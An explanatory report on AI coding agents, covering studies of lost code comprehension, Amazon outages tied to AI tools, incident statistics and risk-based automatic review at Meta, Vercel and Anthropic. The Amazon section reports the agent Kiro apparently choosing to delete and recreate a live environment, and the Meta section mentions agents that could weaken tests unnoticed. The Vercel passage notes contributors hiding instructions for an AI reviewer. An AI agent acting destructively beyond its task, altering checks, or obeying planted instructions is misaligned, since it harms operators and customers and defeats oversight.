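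All the students then had 20 minutes to add features using the limited chatbot, and the two groups did about equally well. The researchers estimate that agent users gained about 18 percentage points from starting with more complete programs but lost about 20 from their weaker understanding. These estimates rely on a statistical model, because the researchers did not randomly assign levels of understanding. If the estimates are right, a team could deliver good software for some time before the loss of understanding outweighed the better starting point.

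The study had no group without AI, and its students were working on a small game, so the results may not carry over to professionals. The 35 participants in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) included professional developers as well as students and university staff. Each participant wrote one short Java program by hand, wrote another with an AI chat, and only read the description of a third. The researchers then planted four or five faults in each of the two written programs and in a ready-made version of the third, and asked the participants to find them.

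| | Written by hand | Written with AI chat | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Time spent looking for faults | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

People were much more familiar with code they had written with AI than with code they had never seen, so prompting and checking do build some understanding. AI saved about ten minutes of writing and added about 30 seconds of searching, but people also missed more faults, finding 80% rather than 88.5%. With four faults in each program, that is about one extra missed fault for every three people, and one missed fault in a payment system could easily waste more than the ten minutes saved.

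Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they found 59% of the faults in their handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34% for the AI-assisted code. That advantage might fade within weeks, which would narrow the gap. But each program was a single short function, and the gap could be much wider in a larger system, where a fault can depend on code in several places.

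All the programs had passed the researchers' tests before the participants looked for faults, so the difference in understanding existed even though the code worked. The participants checked their code about as much with AI as without it, even though AI had saved them ten minutes. One described their approach to the AI-assisted task as "tests pass, zap, done."

Other studies have found smaller effects or none. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), people who used Copilot to work on existing code finished faster and passed more tests but showed no detectable gain in comprehension. Oertel and colleagues also cite a 21-person experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in comprehension overall, though the people who let AI steer their work struggled to understand it. These studies had so few participants that they could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

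### How much people need to understand

Nobody in this debate thinks that programmers should understand everything, but the programmer Geoffrey Litt argued in a 2026 talk that people must "understand to participate". On this view, people need to understand code to catch mistakes, but they also need a rich set of concepts about a program to have good ideas about what it should do next. Without those concepts, they can only accept or reject what the agent offers. Willison agrees, but doesn't mind ignoring the details when a feature just fetches data and displays it. When the core of a program becomes a black box, however, it gets harder to plan anything new.

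In *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, the software engineer Vivek Haldar thinks that the word "debt" makes ignorance sound worse than it is. People borrow to buy houses and businesses borrow to grow, which investors call leverage. A startup that doesn't yet know whether anyone wants its product may be right to build quickly and understand the code later, or never. Haldar also says that programming has always advanced by letting people forget things. Someone who writes a phone app doesn't think about the compiler or the processor, and couldn't keep it all in mind anyway. So programmers need to understand the layer that matters for the decision at hand.

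In the experiment by Oertel and colleagues, the extra time on small tasks was a tiny fraction of the time people saved, which gives Haldar some support. The comparison with borrowing works best for a prototype, because a team that throws the code away never has to go back and understand it. It works less well for software that a company intends to keep, because a borrower knows the size of the debt and the interest rate, while a team usually discovers how much it doesn't understand only when it tries to change something.

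### Whether an agent is like a compiler

Programmers don't read the machine code that their compiler produces, so perhaps they will stop reading the code that agents write. Haldar accepts that agents still make mistakes and so aren't compilers yet, but thinks that for some kinds of app, programmers can already keep the specification and regenerate the code when needed.

AI differs from a compiler in more than reliability. A compiler's input is a program in a language whose precise rules define what almost every valid program does. Two compilers may turn the same program into different machine code, but both versions will behave the same way, apart from bugs and a few cases that the language leaves open. A programmer can therefore reason about the input and ignore the output.

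A request in English doesn't fully determine a program's behaviour. Suppose a shop asks an AI agent to add free delivery on orders over £50. The agent has to decide whether the £50 applies before or after a discount code, whether gift cards count, and what happens when a customer returns half the order. If it doesn't report these decisions, they exist only in the code. Someone who deletes the code and runs the same request again may get different decisions, and customers will notice. This problem would remain even if the agent never made a mistake, because several programs satisfy the request.

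A more detailed specification would narrow the gap, and an agent that listed its assumptions would help people write one. But a specification that settles every case that matters has to contain most of the decisions programmers now make in code, and somebody has to understand those decisions. Programmers would have moved up a layer, as Haldar predicts, but they would still need a theory of the program.

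Libraries are a better comparison, since programmers constantly use library code without reading it. An established library has documentation on how to use it, many other users who have run into its faults, and usually maintainers who know how it works. A function that an agent just wrote may have none of these. A team can provide some of them by giving the function a narrow, well-described job and testing it thoroughly. That may be enough for a tool that resizes pictures, where a failure is easy to see, but relying on it is much riskier for code that decides what customers pay.

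Haldar has a different worry about the present arrangement, drawn from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge argued that automating most of an industrial process leaves people with the rare and difficult failures while taking away the routine work that kept them in practice. Haldar thinks coding agents now put programmers in this position, and the debugging gap in Anthropic's trial is what we would expect if Bainbridge is right. But either side could use her argument, as a reason to make agents reliable enough to need no supervision or as a reason to keep programmers closely involved.

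### Explanations, quizzes and written reasons

An agent can also explain the code it writes. Willison has asked for interactive explanations and a comic strip about a new feature. He also quotes Nathan Baschez's suggestion that the AI write each plan twice, once in technical detail for itself and once as an entertaining essay for the person. *TARS* (Todisco, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 18 participants in which people finished comprehension tasks 26% faster with explanations tailored to their experience and role.

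Having an explanation available doesn't mean that people learn from it. The agent used by Balepur and colleagues summarised every change it made, and its users still understood their code less well. The researchers identified four ways of prompting the agent, and the six people who asked it to explain the code had the lowest average comprehension, at 64%. In Anthropic's trial, by contrast, the two people who asked follow-up questions about the AI's code had the highest average of the six groups. Both groups are too small to prove anything, and confused people may simply ask for more explanations. Storey warns that documentation written by AI can make a team look as if it understands its system when nobody does.

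A quiz would at least reveal whether the explanation had worked. Tavantzis and colleagues reviewed 76 blog posts, articles and other sources by practitioners, and found proposals for "comprehension gates", which hold a change back until someone shows that they understand it. They did not test these proposals. Some indirect evidence comes from psychology. Oertel and colleagues cite three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, with 172 participants each, in which people who relied on an outside aid did worse on a surprise memory test. When people knew about the test beforehand, the loss almost disappeared.

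Those weren't programming tasks, and Anthropic's trial suggests that a warning may not be enough. Anthropic told participants to expect a quiz but also encouraged them to work as quickly as possible, and the group using AI still scored much lower than the group without it. Programmers with a deadline are in a similar position. A gate that can block a change might motivate them more than a quiz with no consequences, though they could also ask an AI for the answers. In early pilots of the trial, between a quarter and a third of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway.

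Smaller changes might help too. In the tic-tac-toe experiment, agent users with shorter programs understood them better. The seven people who accepted the agent's changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while the six who let changes through automatically averaged 62%. The file-by-file group also knew more about web programming beforehand, which probably explains some of the difference. Their average was still below the roughly 84% averaged by students who had written the code themselves.

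Written design records address intent debt more directly. An architectural decision record is a short note of what the team decided, why, and what it chose not to do. Storey recommends writing the record when the team makes the decision, because the reasons are hard to recover later. Both people and agents can then consult it. This seems sensible and easy to do, but Storey doesn't measure how much it helps, and Naur's compiler team failed to absorb the design from extensive notes. Storey also suggests walkthroughs in which developers explain code they didn't write, which would test whether they had absorbed the notes.

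In a blog post about the student team, Storey proposes that at least one person should fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships. This would prevent much of the debt, but it would also limit the team's output to how fast people can read and think, which gives up part of the speed that made agents attractive. A team could apply the rule only to code where a mistake would be expensive or hard to undo, but it would have to identify that code in advance.

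## Amazon's outages and the evidence on failures

If nobody fully understands a piece of code, its flaws may appear only as production incidents, which are failures that happen after customers start using the software. In early 2026 the Financial Times linked AI coding tools to several production incidents at Amazon, and Amazon disputed much of the reporting. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* treats the case as a warning about how companies deploy AI. The case is weaker evidence about AI-written code, because neither the newspaper nor Amazon has publicly identified an outage caused by faulty AI-written code.

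### The AWS interruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a 13-hour interruption to Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they are spending. Four people familiar with the incident told the Financial Times (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*) that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup in which the service ran. Such changes normally needed a second person's approval, but these engineers could make them without it. Employees said that Amazon's AI tools had the same permissions as the people using them.

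A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that there had been at least two such outages in a few months, both small but "entirely foreseeable". Three employees said the earlier one involved Amazon Q Developer, an older AI assistant for programmers.

Amazon called both incidents user error. It said that Kiro requests authorisation before acting by default, and that the engineer in December had broader permissions than expected. In a public reply, Amazon added that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customers had asked about it, and that any tool or person with the same misconfigured permissions could have caused it. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Amazon had told the newspaper that the other incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service", but its public reply called the claim that a second event had affected AWS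 entirely false.

In both accounts of the December incident, an engineer had too much access and nobody else had to approve the work. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented the damage, whatever the tool. But an ordinary script with the same permissions deletes an environment only if somebody has told it to, whereas Kiro apparently did so without being told. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands on live systems at all, with or without AI.

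### The retail outages of March 2026

In early March Amazon's shopping website and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account details, and Amazon blamed a faulty software deployment. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that this was one of four high-severity incidents on the retail site in a single week.

Amazon's retail engineers discussed the outages at their weekly operations meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for the meeting, which described a "trend of incidents" in recent months. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" and a "high blast radius" among the incidents' characteristics, the latter meaning that a single fault affected many systems or customers. According to the note, Amazon also hadn't fully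 established safeguards for some new uses of AI. Roytburg adds that an early version of the note traced the pattern back to the third quarter of 2025, and that someone deleted the reference to AI-assisted changes before the meeting. They may have deleted it because it was wrong or only because it was embarrassing.

Amazon replied that it routinely reviews outages in such meetings and that the incidents that week were unrelated. Only one involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that AWS had no part in them. It also said that its systems had let one team's mistake spread further than it should have, and that it had since updated its internal guidance.

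Amazon's reply covers outages in one week, while the briefing note described a trend over several months. Amazon could therefore be right about that week even if AI-assisted changes contributed to earlier incidents. Job cuts are another possible cause, as several engineers told the Financial Times that layoffs had left their units handling more urgent incidents each day, which Amazon also disputes. When The Register asked about the wider pattern for *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*, Amazon stood by an earlier statement that it had seen no compelling evidence of more incidents with AI tools, but it gave no data that would let outsiders check.

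The two sides also disagree about approvals. According to the Financial Times, the retail executive Dave Treadwell wrote in the note that junior and mid-level engineers require a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) presented this as a new rule. Amazon says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI. Treadwell's wording, as the newspaper reports it, could describe an existing practice, in which case both accounts would be more or less true. Roytburg reports that CNBC found Treadwell also planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

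A sign-off rule like this would add work for senior engineers, who are already in short supply as reviewers. It also might not have prevented the one March incident that Amazon links to AI, because an engineer who acts on an AI tool's advice may not consider the resulting change AI-assisted.

In February the Financial Times reported that Amazon had a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. By November the company had revised its guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use, according to *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026).

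### Bad code, too much access and human error

Reports on Amazon often mix up three causes of failure that need different remedies.

| Cause | What goes wrong | What would help | Example at Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty AI-written code | A change contains a mistake that reviewers and tests miss | Closer review, better tests | None publicly identified |
| An agent with too much access | The agent does something harmful to a live system | Narrower permissions, a second person's approval | Cost Explorer, December 2025 |
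| Human error | Someone misjudges a situation or follows bad advice | Accurate documentation, limits on how far a mistake can spread | One retail outage, March 2026 |

Incidents can have more than one cause. In December an engineer's agent had too much access, but that was also a human error, because somebody had set the permissions wrongly. In March the out-of-date advice came from an AI tool, which may have made its age harder to notice. An old wiki page shows when it was last edited, but an AI tool's summary may leave out the date.

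Reading more code would probably not have helped much in either case. In December, Kiro caused harm by acting on a running system, and a reviewer who saw only the code might never have known about it. So the known Amazon incidents are better evidence for limiting what agents can do than for reading everything they write.

### DORA's findings on stability

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, studies how fast teams deliver software (throughput) and how often their releases fail or need unplanned fixes (stability). Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals and found that teams that used more AI had higher throughput but lower stability. TechTarget (2025) reports that in DORA's 2024 survey, greater AI use was associated with lower throughput as well as lower stability.

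DORA's explanation is that AI exposes weaknesses later in the process. Google Cloud (2025) says that making more changes leads to instability unless a team has good automated tests, careful version control and fast feedback. Teams gain more from AI if their software is loosely coupled, meaning a change to one part rarely breaks another.

These findings are correlations based on what people report about their own teams. RedMonk, a technology analyst firm, notes that DORA also changed its measures in 2025, so comparisons with earlier years are less reliable. The lower stability may be temporary. DORA's Nathen Harvey told TechTarget he wasn't surprised that throughput improved first, because teams are always under pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

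Some evidence suggests improvement. CircleCI, which sells automated building and testing, analysed more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), reports that the success rate on main branches, the shared versions of programs, had recovered from a five-year low and that developers were repairing broken branches sooner. These are mostly failures that automatic checks catch, so we can't tell from them whether customers had fewer problems.

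DORA's most recent figures come from a May 2026 report on the return on investment in AI. *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026) lists three of them: incidents per pull request were up 242%, monthly incidents were up nearly 60%, and the share of changes that fail rose from 5% to 6% in DORA's model.

The first two figures can't describe the same set of pull requests. If incidents per pull request rose to 3.42 times their old level while total incidents rose to only 1.6 times theirs, the number of pull requests must have fallen by 53%. But the same report associates AI with teams completing more work. The figures may come from different samples, or the 242% may be an average of each team's own increase, which would count a small team that went from one incident to five as much as a large one that went from 100 to 500. The third figure is only a 20% increase in the failure rate, so the three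 are a poor basis for a single estimate of how much riskier each change has become.

### What companies that sell tools have counted

The 242% figure in DORA's report may come from Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work. Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development* reports a similar result from Faros, that incidents per merged change had more than tripled. If DORA was quoting Faros, the two findings are one piece of evidence.

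Faros used two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. Records don't rely on people's memories, but they do depend on each company logging incidents the same way throughout. If teams became more careful about recording small incidents during those two years, the recorded incident rate would rise even if their software hadn't got worse.

Faros also found that pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. If this is a rise in their number, the unreviewed share may have fallen, because the total number of pull requests could have risen by more. TechTarget reports that in a January survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells a code-scanning tool, only 48% said they always check AI-generated code before committing it, though someone else may still check it later.

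Neither figure shows that unreviewed code fails more often than reviewed code. A fair comparison would need changes of similar risk in both groups. Teams are probably most willing to skip review for trivial changes, so a simple comparison could make unreviewed code look safer than it is.

CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, counted problems in the code itself and found 10.83 issues per AI-written pull request, 68% more than the 6.45 per human-written one. CodeRabbit benefits if companies worry about AI-written code, but a more basic problem is that it counted issues per pull request and not per line, so the comparison doesn't adjust for the length of the pull requests.

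LinearB, another company that sells software for tracking engineering work, found that AI-assisted pull requests were 2.6 times as large as unassisted ones at the 75th percentile, the size that three-quarters of pull requests don't exceed. If that ratio held for the average pull request in CodeRabbit's sample, the AI-written code would have had 35% fewer issues per line than the human-written code. If the AI-written pull requests were only 6% larger, their code would have had 58% more.

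Counting faults per line has its own bias, since agents write wordy code. If a person solves a problem in 50 lines and an agent takes 100, each with one fault, the agent's fault rate per line is half as high, but the customer gets the same feature with the same number of faults. Issues found in review also don't necessarily lead to failures in use, since many concern readability and developers can fix the serious ones before merging.

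### How incidents can rise when code is no worse

InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify's merged changes per month more than doubled with AI-assisted development. In response, the company reviewed its quality and reliability controls and changed its testing, monitoring and capacity to undo releases. An increase on that scale can cause problems even if AI writes code as well as people do.

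Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month and 2% of them cause an incident, for a total of 20 incidents. If coding agents raise that to 2,000 changes a month and the rate stays at 2%, the company has 40 incidents. The last column below shows the number of incidents if each change also becomes twice as long and the fault rate per line stays the same.

| | Before agents | Twice as many changes | Twice as many, each twice as long |
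|---|---|---|---|
| Changes per month | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Lines per change | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Incidents per 10,000 lines | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Incidents per 100 changes | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Incidents per month | 20 | 40 | 80 |

The fault rate per line is the same in all three columns, but the company has four times as many incidents in the last column. Its incidents per change have also doubled, so someone could easily conclude that AI writes worse code. To get back to 20 incidents a month, the company would have to cut its fault rate per line by three-quarters.

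Twice as many incidents might be acceptable if customers got twice as much useful software, but the gains in finished work seem to be smaller. At the 655 companies that Chen and Stratton studied, pull requests rose more than resolved issues. If the fault rate per pull request had stayed constant, there would have been about 19% more incidents for each resolved issue, though bug reports at those companies didn't rise significantly.

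### Why it is hard to say what AI caused

People and AI increasingly write code together. An engineer may plan a change with a chatbot, have an agent write most of it, and then rewrite the important part. Teams that use AI to build and test their software have trouble tracking which changes it made, according to a JetBrains survey described in Help Net Security's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026).

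Even if incidents are labeled accurately, a high share involving AI doesn't show that AI-assisted changes are riskier. If AI helps with 80% of a company's changes, and those changes are exactly as safe as the rest, about 80% of the incidents that changes cause will involve AI. Amazon's briefing note linked AI-assisted changes to a trend of incidents, but we can't tell whether those changes were unusually risky without knowing what share of Amazon's changes were AI-assisted.

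Teams that adopt AI early also differ from teams that don't. Some are well run and have the tests to catch an agent's mistakes, which would make AI look safer than it is. Others adopt it because they are behind schedule, and would have released rushed code anyway. Comparing the same team before and after adoption removes some of these differences, but layoffs or a new deadline can come at the same time as the tools. Companies may also differ in whether they give AI the riskier or the safer work.

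Failures can cluster without AI being the cause. After a string of outages at large companies and US agencies in November 2026, the companies and the government said they had found no evidence of a common cause, the Associated Press reported that month.

The most useful evidence would come from tracing each incident, security flaw or revert to the change that caused it, and comparing AI-written and human-written changes of similar size and risk. Outsiders can count reverts in public projects, but a revert may only mean that a team changed its mind. Companies rarely publish full records of their incidents.

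Such a comparison would also have to allow for faults that surface late. A mistake in a checkout page may show up within minutes, while a security flaw can go unnoticed for years. Suppose 2% of changes cause an incident, always six months after the merge. If the monthly number of changes doubles in that time, dividing this month's incidents by this month's changes would give a failure rate of 1%, half the true rate, because the incidents come from the smaller number of changes merged six months ago. The company would seem to be getting safer, but its monthly incidents would keep rising for another six months even if it stopped increasing its output today.

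## Meta's system for deciding which changes need a human reader

Meta investigates what triggered each of its production incidents, and if it was a code change, experts identify which one. Meta used these records to train a model that estimates how likely a new change is to cause an incident. Meta now combines that estimate with an AI reviewer and fixed rules to merge some changes that no human has read.

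Meta's system is called RADAR, for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026), a paper by its developers, describes the system and the pressure that led to it. The amount of code per developer roughly tripled in a year because changes became longer and more numerous, and agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth in the number of changes. Meanwhile, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell (the paper doesn't give the figures), and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

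### How a change gets through RADAR

RADAR first sorts changes by author. Some come from codemods, programs that make the same kind of edit in many files, such as renaming a function. If a codemod follows fixed rules, engineers can approve it once, and its changes skip the risk score and the AI review. Other codemods use AI, so their edits vary and RADAR checks each change.

Many automated changes come from RACER, Meta's agent for routine jobs such as removing dead code (code that no longer does anything). RACER follows stored instructions called runbooks. At the time of the study, it was merging about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

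| Source of the change | Risk score needed to skip review |
|---|---|
| Codemod with fixed rules | None, once engineers approve the codemod |
| Trusted RACER runbook | Among the safest 50% of changes |
| Other AI sources | Among the safest 20% |
| Human author | Among the safest 5% |

Each part of the company can override these defaults. One has loosened the threshold for bots so much that it effectively relies on the AI reviewer alone.

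Meta is ten times as permissive with a trusted runbook as with its own engineers. A runbook does the same job thousands of times, so Meta can check how that job has gone before, whereas an engineer's next change may be unlike any earlier one. A runbook qualifies only if it has caused no incidents in the past 60 days, people have rarely reverted or rejected its changes, and it has merged enough changes for Meta to judge its record. Practitioners in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* trust people's changes more than AI's, even on routine work. When a tidying-up change had passed its automatic checks, 86.2% would accept it without further explanation if a person had written it, but only 73.6% if AI had.

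Some code goes to a person whatever its score. RADAR excludes open-source code, code covered by the US law on financial reporting, and code that needs additional reviews. For human authors, it also excludes certain files and phrases, and checks the author's role and experience. Runbooks with words such as "test" in their names can't merge automatically either, because an agent able to change tests unnoticed could weaken another safeguard.

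If the risk score is low enough, an AI reviewer reads the code. It sorts each edit into safe categories, such as dead-code removal, formatting, added logging and new tests, or flags a risk, such as a bug, a security hole or a large structural change. The change goes to a person if the reviewer flags any risk or rates its own confidence that the change is safe below 8 out of 10. A rating of 8 doesn't mean that eight in ten such changes are safe, and Adams and colleagues don't report how often the reviewer is right at that level.

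The automatic builds and tests must also be in an acceptable state. An approved bot change then waits for a set time, during which anyone can still reject it. Each runbook also has a daily cap, from 10 changes up to 2,000 for those with the best records, which limits the damage a faulty runbook can do before someone notices.

If a human-written change passes the checks, its author can merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. If it also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to review it. The author can still choose to wait for a person to review the change before merging it.

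### Two changes on their way through

Suppose Meta's code contains an unused function for a discount that ended last year. A trusted runbook finds it and submits a change that deletes it. The runbook has a clean record and hasn't reached its cap, and the file isn't in an excluded area. The risk score puts the change in the safest half. The AI reviewer finds only dead-code removal and rates its confidence at 9. The tests pass, nobody objects during the delay, and the change merges without a human reading it.

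The deletion could still go wrong, because some programs build a function's name while running, so a search of the code can miss the one place that uses it. If the deletion causes an incident, the runbook loses its clean 60-day record and can no longer merge automatically. Meta can also ban the runbook permanently.

Suppose an engineer changes one line so that an existing discount applies to orders over £40 instead of £50. The tests pass, but the file has caused an incident before, so the risk score may well fall outside the safest 5%. Even if it doesn't, the AI reviewer is supposed to check that the change doesn't alter business logic that needs human judgement, and this one does. The change therefore goes to a colleague, who can ask whether anyone meant to give the discount to more customers.

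The line between the two kinds is less clear than these examples suggest. RADAR's AI reviewer may also approve changes to what the software does if it assesses them as correct and low-risk.

### What the risk score can tell

Adams and colleagues give the example of a score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. To see what that means in practice, we can add an incident rate from an earlier Meta study. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, found 305 incidents among 181,052 changes in one part of the company, or about 0.17%. In 100,000 changes, that gives:

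| | Changes | Changes that cause incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 102 | 1.02% |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 68 | 0.076% |

A flagged change is about 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. But 99% of flagged changes are harmless, and 40% of incidents come from changes the score didn't flag. The score is therefore useful for deciding where to look first, but it is a poor test of whether a particular change is dangerous.

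The best model in the 2024 study was weaker than this example. When it flagged 10% of changes, it caught 42.3% of the incidents, so a flagged change was 6.6 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. When it flagged half of the changes, it caught 88.5%.

Meta built the score for code freezes, periods such as the Black Friday sales when it stops most changes to avoid outages. The score let engineers keep merging the safer changes. Meta (2025) says that engineers merged more than 10,000 changes during one such period in 2024 with minimal impact on users.

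An older version used about a dozen facts about each change, including the number of files, the complexity of the code, earlier incidents in the same file and the author's experience. It might flag a change that only added comments because of earlier incidents in that file. The newer version is a language model that reads the title, the test plan and the code.

The size of a change alone is a poor guide to its risk. Kurup (2026), in *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, tested a similar model at Amazon's Prime Video and found that the number of lines added or deleted was a noisy predictor, while structural complexity was much more informative. PagerDuty, which sells software for handling incidents, also points out that a one-line change to billing can be riskier than a much larger update to the documentation.

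The model in the 2024 study was trained on changes made in 2022 and early 2023, before coding agents were common. Abreu and colleagues warned that it might get worse over time and need retraining. Meta has presumably retrained it since, but Adams and colleagues don't report how well the current score works on code written by agents. That code may fail in different ways from code written by people.

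### Half a million changes

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them, about 62%. At its peak it reviewed 25,000 a day. The changes it merged were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. The paper doesn't include the total number of changes made at Meta, so we can't tell what share of the review work RADAR has taken over.

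It doesn't give the number of incidents either. At the 0.17% rate from the 2024 study, 535,290 changes would cause about 900 incidents, and a fiftieth of that is 18. If this rough estimate is close, a few more or fewer incidents would noticeably change the ratio.

The rates are also per change reviewed, including changes that RADAR didn't merge. If all the reverts and incidents came from changes it did merge, the rates per merged change would be 1.6 times as high, at about 54% of the normal revert rate and one thirty-first of the normal incident rate. They would be lower if some came from changes that RADAR passed to people.

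During the rollout, Meta relaxed a risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. Adams and colleagues conclude that this increased the number of automatic approvals without making the software less safe. They may be right, but they report an approval rate (60.31%) only for the period after Meta relaxed the threshold, and their revert and incident rates combine all 535,290 changes. Comparing the two periods would require all three rates for each.

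### Why the incident rate is so low

RADAR picks out the changes least likely to cause trouble and leaves the rest to human reviewers. The changes it picks would probably have had a low incident rate whoever reviewed them, and the comparison group contains all the risky work. These results therefore don't show that machines review code better than people do.

In the 2024 study, the half of the changes that the best model ranked safest caused only 11.5% of the incidents, so their incident rate was about an eighth of the other half's. Meta's normal process included peer review for both halves, so the difference came from the changes themselves. RADAR narrows the selection further with its exclusions, stricter thresholds for many sources and an AI reviewer that rejects anything complicated. These filters could plausibly account for the gap between an eighth and a fiftieth.

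A footnote in the RADAR paper gives more direct evidence. Experts examined all the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them, although the wording is unclear. If so, skipping review led to no additional incidents. But the experts worked for Meta, and it is hard to say afterwards what a reviewer would have noticed.

A better test would be a randomised trial in which Meta sends half of the changes that RADAR approves to human reviewers anyway and compares the results. The closest published comparison comes from Vercel, a web hosting company that uses an AI model to label each pull request as low or high risk. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) reports that none of the 671 low-risk pull requests that skipped review was reverted, compared with two of the 513 that were reviewed.

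The groups in that comparison are much more alike than the ones in Meta's. The normal revert rate for the whole project was 1.7%, but for low-risk changes that people reviewed it was 0.39%, so most of the apparent safety came from selecting low-risk changes. The numbers are too small to show that skipping review is better. If review made no difference, both reverts would fall in the reviewed group about one time in five. Zero reverts in 671 unreviewed changes is also compatible with a true revert rate of up to 0.6%. Engineers chose which changes to have reviewed, and they may have picked the ones they were less sure of. Still, any harm from skipping review must have been small, at least in the period that Vercel measured.

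### Whether risky changes get more attention

Adams and colleagues report that RADAR lowered the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which is impossible because a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. Houck takes the figure to mean 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%. It could also mean that human-reviewed changes took 330% longer, which would make the reduction 77%. Time spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35%. Some of the saving may come from which changes were selected, since simple changes are quicker to review.

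Triage is supposed to speed up merging and also give people more time for dangerous changes. The RADAR paper doesn't measure whether people use the time that way, but reviewers at Vercel seem to have done so. Their workload fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5, and large, high-risk changes got their first review after 9 hours instead of 24.7. The share of high-risk reviews that raised a security concern rose from 6.3% to 27.2%. Vercel had also begun showing engineers each change's risk label and the reasons for it, so the labels may have prompted some of those concerns.

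*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes a randomised trial on the riskiest 5% of changes at Meta. The trial split 15,794 of these changes into two groups. In one group, Meta assigned each change an extra reviewer and warned the change's author if they tried to merge it before that reviewer or another recommended reviewer had approved it. The author could override the warning by giving a reason.

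The extra reviewer led to 6% more comments, and authors abandoned 13% more of their changes. The share of changes below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.6%. The time from submission to merge increased by only 0.45%. But the time reviewers spent actively looking at each change rose by 1%, which is surprisingly little for an additional reader. The trial didn't measure incidents, and a lower risk score is an imperfect substitute because an author can sometimes lower the score without making the change safer.

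More attention doesn't guarantee a better decision, either. The one change that caused an incident during Vercel's experiment altered how the site redirected visitors. The AI had correctly labelled it high risk, but a person reviewed and approved it.

### How other companies sort changes

Anthropic's Claude Code team sorts code changes into three levels of risk. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) says the team aims to minimize human review time without increasing reverts or incidents. A Japanese summary of the post, @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, explains the system. Low-risk changes, such as documentation and features for internal use, need no human approval if they pass the automated reviews. Ordinary product changes need one approval, and the riskiest code needs two. A second AI model can still flag a change for human review when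 its risk level doesn't require it.

Anthropic can be more permissive partly because it can undo mistakes quickly. New behaviour usually reaches its own employees first, and engineers can switch it off without releasing a new version.

Between June and September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share reverted fell by over 40%. If merges exactly doubled and the share reverted fell by exactly 40%, the team reverted about 20% more changes in total. Users may therefore have encountered slightly more faults, even though each change was safer by this measure.

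Vercel's system is simpler, with only two risk levels. Changes to sign-in, payments, security or infrastructure are supposed to go to a person, while changes to styling, documentation and tests usually don't. The AI model labels 92% of security changes as high risk and misses the rest. Whatever the model decides, Vercel requires a human reviewer for any change that touches a protected file or at least 100 files.

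Vercel also has to guard against contributors who hide instructions for the AI in their code. It strips out invisible characters, doesn't let the model run anything, and never automatically approves changes from people it doesn't trust.

Companies differ a lot in how many changes they accept without human review. At Vercel, 58% of pull requests in the project merge without a human reviewer. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that agents drive over 93% of pull requests at the company, which makes customer-service software, but only about 19% get automatic approval. These shares depend on the kind of software as well as on how much each company trusts AI. Vercel's project, for example, includes a marketing site and documentation.

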